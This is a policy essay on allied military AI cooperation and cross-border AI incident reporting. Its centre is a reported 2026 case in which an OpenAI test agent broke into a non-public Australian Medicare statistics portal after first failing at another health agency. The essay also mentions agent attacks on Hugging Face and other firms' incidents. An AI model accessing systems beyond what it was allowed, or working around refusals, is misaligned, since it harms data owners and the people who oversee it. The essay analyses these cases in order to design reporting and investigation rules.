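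The tenth meeting, in October 2024, was the first in person and concentrated on putting responsible AI into practice, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). The eleventh, in June 2025, covered choosing uses for AI and making them work. CDAO (2025) describes the partnership as a forum for exchanging best practices. Officials can use it to learn how an ally tests its systems, but no ally has to change anything afterwards.

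It is hard to tell how active the partnership still is. In December 2025 the June meeting was still the newest entry on CDAO's blog. The Pentagon had also moved the office down its hierarchy that year, placing it within the research and engineering department when it had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared this would sideline its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, argued that the move helped it deliver AI faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Both could be right, since an office focused on delivering AI to American troops may have less time for a discussion forum with allies.

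### Will other allies follow or fall behind?

Supporters of small groups can point to several texts that spread beyond the states that wrote them. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. NATO's six principles of 2021 include a counterpart to each and add lawfulness. Close to 60 countries had endorsed the American declaration on responsible military AI by October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). In an older and more technical example, a board of the Five Eyes militaries publishes communications procedures that NATO forces also use.

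AUKUS has also brought some of its experiments to NATO. In June 2025, the three countries tested ways to pass information from uncrewed systems to one another's computers at CWIX, the exercise in Poland where NATO members check the connections between their own systems (Royal Navy, 2025). If AUKUS engineers use interfaces that other countries can copy, NATO could adopt the results without repeating the work.

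But technology has spread much less freely than texts. One commenter on the trade exemption suggested adding Canada, and another wanted a general licence for the partners to pass unclassified military items to NATO and Five Eyes countries. The State Department refused both, mainly because Congress had written the law for Britain and Australia. Canada has a separate exemption for certain unclassified items, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*. So even the five countries that share the most intelligence do not have equal access to American military technology.

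Inside NATO, this could divide allies into those who see the models and test results and those who receive only the targets. The second group might reasonably distrust those targets. France or Poland would have little reason to welcome a finished standard that it had no part in writing, especially one that suited American products.

A small group can also be slow. The three AUKUS states took nearly five years to announce their first "signature project" under the second pillar, equipment for underwater drones, and Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) mentions criticism of the slow progress. Three governments still have an easier task than NATO's 32, but having fewer members does not make up for an excluded list that covers the technology they want to share.

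On balance, it makes sense for a small group to develop test methods first. It can try them on real systems and discard any methods that don't work, which a NATO committee would struggle to do. The group should publish its methods even if it keeps the models and data secret, and let any ally that meets the same conditions join the tests. It should also warn outsiders about faults in systems they use.

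The submarine-hunting software would be a good place to try this. Norway also flies the P-8, and watches Russian submarines in waters where Australian crews rarely go. The AUKUS states could give Norway their test method immediately, so that Norwegian crews could check their own software the same way. But they would probably need Washington's permission to share the algorithm itself.

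## Reporting AI failures between allies: the Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. OpenAI found out in August and told Australia in September by emailing a public inbox. Australia belongs to both Five Eyes and AUKUS, but neither partnership helped. The damage was minor, but the case is useful to military allies because official documents published since then show where the delays occurred.

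### Ninety-two days

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, without the usual public safeguards, by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into non-public files through a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records.

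OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old tests, after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later.

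| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia has the email, but the prime minister's office has not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI may have found the breach slightly before 12 August, which would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second. Either way, a deadline that starts at discovery could have removed only the second stage, and Australia would still have waited more than seven weeks for OpenAI to notice the breach.

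Australia was responsible for the third stage. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The rating was reasonable, but it probably delayed the news from reaching senior levels of government. Australia's AI Safety Institute, its national cyber security coordinator and the prime minister's office all learned of the incident on 19 September.

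Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted more facts before speaking and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

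OpenAI has since begun monitoring its training models in real time. Kwon said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another case within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The first official account was incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

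Other companies have been slow too. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Both figures come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security company executive.

### No law required the email

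OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but OpenAI did not hold the Medicare data, and the files apparently contained no personal details.

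A statutory deadline would not have guaranteed speed. Organisations have 30 days to assess whether they must report a suspected privacy breach. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed breaches in time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

Criminal law also fitted the case badly. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data applies to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. No employee seems to have asked the agent to break in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, though no court has considered the question. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

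On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, but kept the full report secret. It plans to create a regulator that could punish companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. For now the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Australia also wants to work with other countries on common standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to the *Terms of Reference* with which the prime minister's department (PM&C) set up the review.

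### What American agreements and NATO contracts add

The main American agreement of 2026 is the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026), a Greek account of the text, the auditor and the internal teams report to that committee. Their reports could improve a company's behaviour, but they go to its own directors.

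In December the White House and the companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord. They are to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account mentions a duty to notify governments or others harmed by a failure. Democratic senator Mark Warner has asked Congress to make incident reporting mandatory.

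Other agreements are harder to assess. According to Tom's Hardware, the companies' arrangements with CAISI, the US testing centre, provide for voluntary evaluation before a model's release, but the Medicare breach happened during a company's internal test. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that the full text of the Department of War's classified agreements with Google and OpenAI is not public. Nor is the full text of the NCIA's contracts with Palantir and OpenAI. Any of these agreements could contain a strict notification clause, but an ally outside the agreement would have no obvious way to find out or to enforce it.

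### If the portal had been military

If an American military unit had been running the agent, and the agent had entered a classified Australian network that tracks ammunition, the United States would be responsible for the intrusion as a state. A military's acts count as its government's, while a private company's normally do not.

Yet Australia might have learned less. OpenAI would probably have reported to the Pentagon, not to the public inbox. The report would have been classified American information, which Australia could read only with American permission. If Australian analysts had spotted the intrusion first, they would have had to guess whether it was a malfunction or a Chinese attack, and they might have guessed wrong during a crisis.

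Secrecy would also have removed the pressure that made OpenAI apologise. Albanese could complain to journalists in New York, and members of parliament could question Kwon in public. Neither would be easy if the failure involved a secret network, so military allies need to agree on the duty to report before anything goes wrong.

### How NATO investigates an aircraft accident

Air forces have faced a similar problem with crashes. In January 2015 a Greek F-16 crashed into parked aircraft while taking off from Albacete in Spain during a multinational training course. The crash killed the two Greek crew and nine French airmen. Greece operated the aircraft, Spain owned the base and France lost the most people, so all three had good reason to want a part in the investigation.

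The NATO standard for such cases is STANAG 3531, which covers safety investigations of accidents involving military aircraft, missiles and drones. When one member's aircraft crashes in another member's territory, the state that operates the aircraft normally leads the investigation, and the host can send an observer. Members whose aircraft are involved in the same accident can investigate it together.

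The operator is a sensible choice to lead the investigation because it has the maintenance records and knows the aircraft. But it also has an interest in a lenient verdict, so the observer matters. An observer who watches investigators examine the wreckage can tell whether they ignored a broken part. A government couldn't tell this from a summary alone, which is all Germany would have received from the American tests of cluster shells.

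An AI rule could copy this arrangement. The state that runs the system would lead the investigation, and any state whose network or forces were harmed by the failure could send an observer. A company that supplied the model would have to give the investigators its records. If a company ran the system itself, as OpenAI did, the affected state should probably lead, since the company's home government might have little interest in the matter.

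### Safety findings and blame

Safety investigations are meant to prevent the next accident. Investigators at Albacete concluded that a cockpit control was out of position, probably because loose papers had moved it. Every air force that flies the F-16 could use that finding immediately, whether or not anyone deserved punishment.

The US Air Force runs two investigations after a serious crash, because a mechanic who expects his words to end his career has a strong reason to say nothing. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force does not use their confidential statements to discipline them. A separate board then gathers its own evidence and writes a public report, which can lead to legal action. Both boards can use the wreckage and flight data. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a US appeals court protected confidential statements to a safety board but allowed the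 disclosure of some findings by mechanics who had examined the wreckage.

That distinction between statements and physical evidence would suit AI well. An engineer who switched off a safeguard to finish a test on time may be the only person who can explain a failure, so the rule should protect what she tells the safety investigators. It should not protect the system's logs, because a company could then hide evidence from prosecutors by putting it in a safety report.

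Australia is trying both to encourage openness and to punish misconduct. Its review suggests protecting people who report incidents and near misses, much as existing "Limited Use" rules restrict what officials may do with information that companies give them about cyber attacks. It also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This offence could deter the reports that the protection is meant to encourage, unless prosecutors have to build their case without the protected statements.

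The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because fines are too small to matter to them. The aviation model allows this, as long as someone other than the safety investigators brings the case.

### The terms of an AI incident rule

The following rule is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. The last column applies it to the Medicare breach as though OpenAI had been an ally.

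| Point to settle | Possible rule | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An AI system exceeds its permitted limits and affects another ally's network, data or forces, or tries to and fails | The failed attempt on the health institute would have counted too |
| Deadline | A first notice within 24 hours of suspicion, or one hour during an operation, with updates later | Australia would have heard by about 13 August |
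| Recipient | A duty officer in the affected state, then every other user of the system | The notice would not have sat in a public inbox |
| Logs | The operator and the affected ally each keep their own for five years | Australia could have checked OpenAI's account against its own records |
| Suspension | The operator stops using that version for that task until it finds the cause, and each ally may disconnect itself | Similar tests would have stopped in August |

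Allies are likely to argue most over the definition of a reportable incident. A proposed American framework relies on the term "critical safety incident" without making clear what it covers, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). In October the US standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. According to TechRadar, the guidance leaves out cases in which an attacker feeds the model hidden instructions or has tampered with it beforehand. Allies should include those cases, because an enemy who had fooled one ally's copy of a model could try the same attack on the others.

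The definition should include near misses because they can precede a breach. If an alarm had gone off when the agent tried to get non-public data from the health institute, somebody might have stopped it before it reached Medicare. But agents run into blocked pages all the time, and a duty officer who receives 500 notices a day will stop reading them. A daily count would be enough for routine refusals, with a full notice only when an agent tries to get around a refusal.

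Operators would have to keep logs for much longer than a month. OpenAI could find a June breach in August only because it still had the records. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the period for which Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data, the evidence would have been gone by mid-July. In a NIST workshop covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that investigators cannot always replace missing logs by rerunning the model. But searching logs is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, a rate few defence ministries could afford.

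Allies may have to accept disagreement about whether to suspend a shared AI system. After an American Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard, Japan stopped flying its own Ospreys and asked the United States to suspend most flights of those based there. American forces kept flying them until 6 December, when early evidence of an equipment fault led the United States to ground its whole fleet. An ally worried about a shared AI system could similarly stop using its own copy while its partner kept using the system. The rule could at least require the partner to explain in writing, within a day, why it thinks continued use is safe.

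### Why governments might refuse

Anyone who reads a failure report learns where a system is weak. If 32 governments learn that a program misses tanks in snow, a spy in any of them can tell Russia when to attack. Services Australia had a similar worry, and its security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Allies could give the details only to the affected state and send the others a short warning with the version and the precaution to take. Even "do not rely on version 4 in snow" would be valuable to an enemy, so commanders might need the power to delay the wider warning for a few days while engineers fix the fault. They should have to record their reason for each delay, because otherwise they would delay every warning.

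Reports could also reveal operations. A notice that software misidentified lorries on a particular road shows that someone was planning strikes there. Most users don't need the place and time, so the notice can leave them out. Spying is harder to handle because allies sometimes spy on each other, and no government will report an AI agent that it deliberately sent into an ally's network. If the agent were caught, the government could claim that it had malfunctioned, although the observer and the logs would make that lie harder to sustain.

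The financial risk of promptly reporting a failure to another NATO government is smaller than it looks, though lawyers will worry that the notice amounts to an admission of fault. Under their 1951 agreement on the status of forces, NATO members waive many claims against one another for damage to military property. When one member's forces injure civilians in another member's country while on duty, the visiting state usually pays three quarters of the compensation and the host pays the rest. The agreement predates AI, so the allies would have to confirm that it covers harm caused by software.

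Companies have no such waiver, and their lawyers may advise them to investigate for a month before saying anything, as OpenAI did. A contract can change that advice by barring the use of a first notice as an admission of fault and by charging a penalty for each day of delay. The NCIA could put both terms in its contracts without waiting for a NATO standard.
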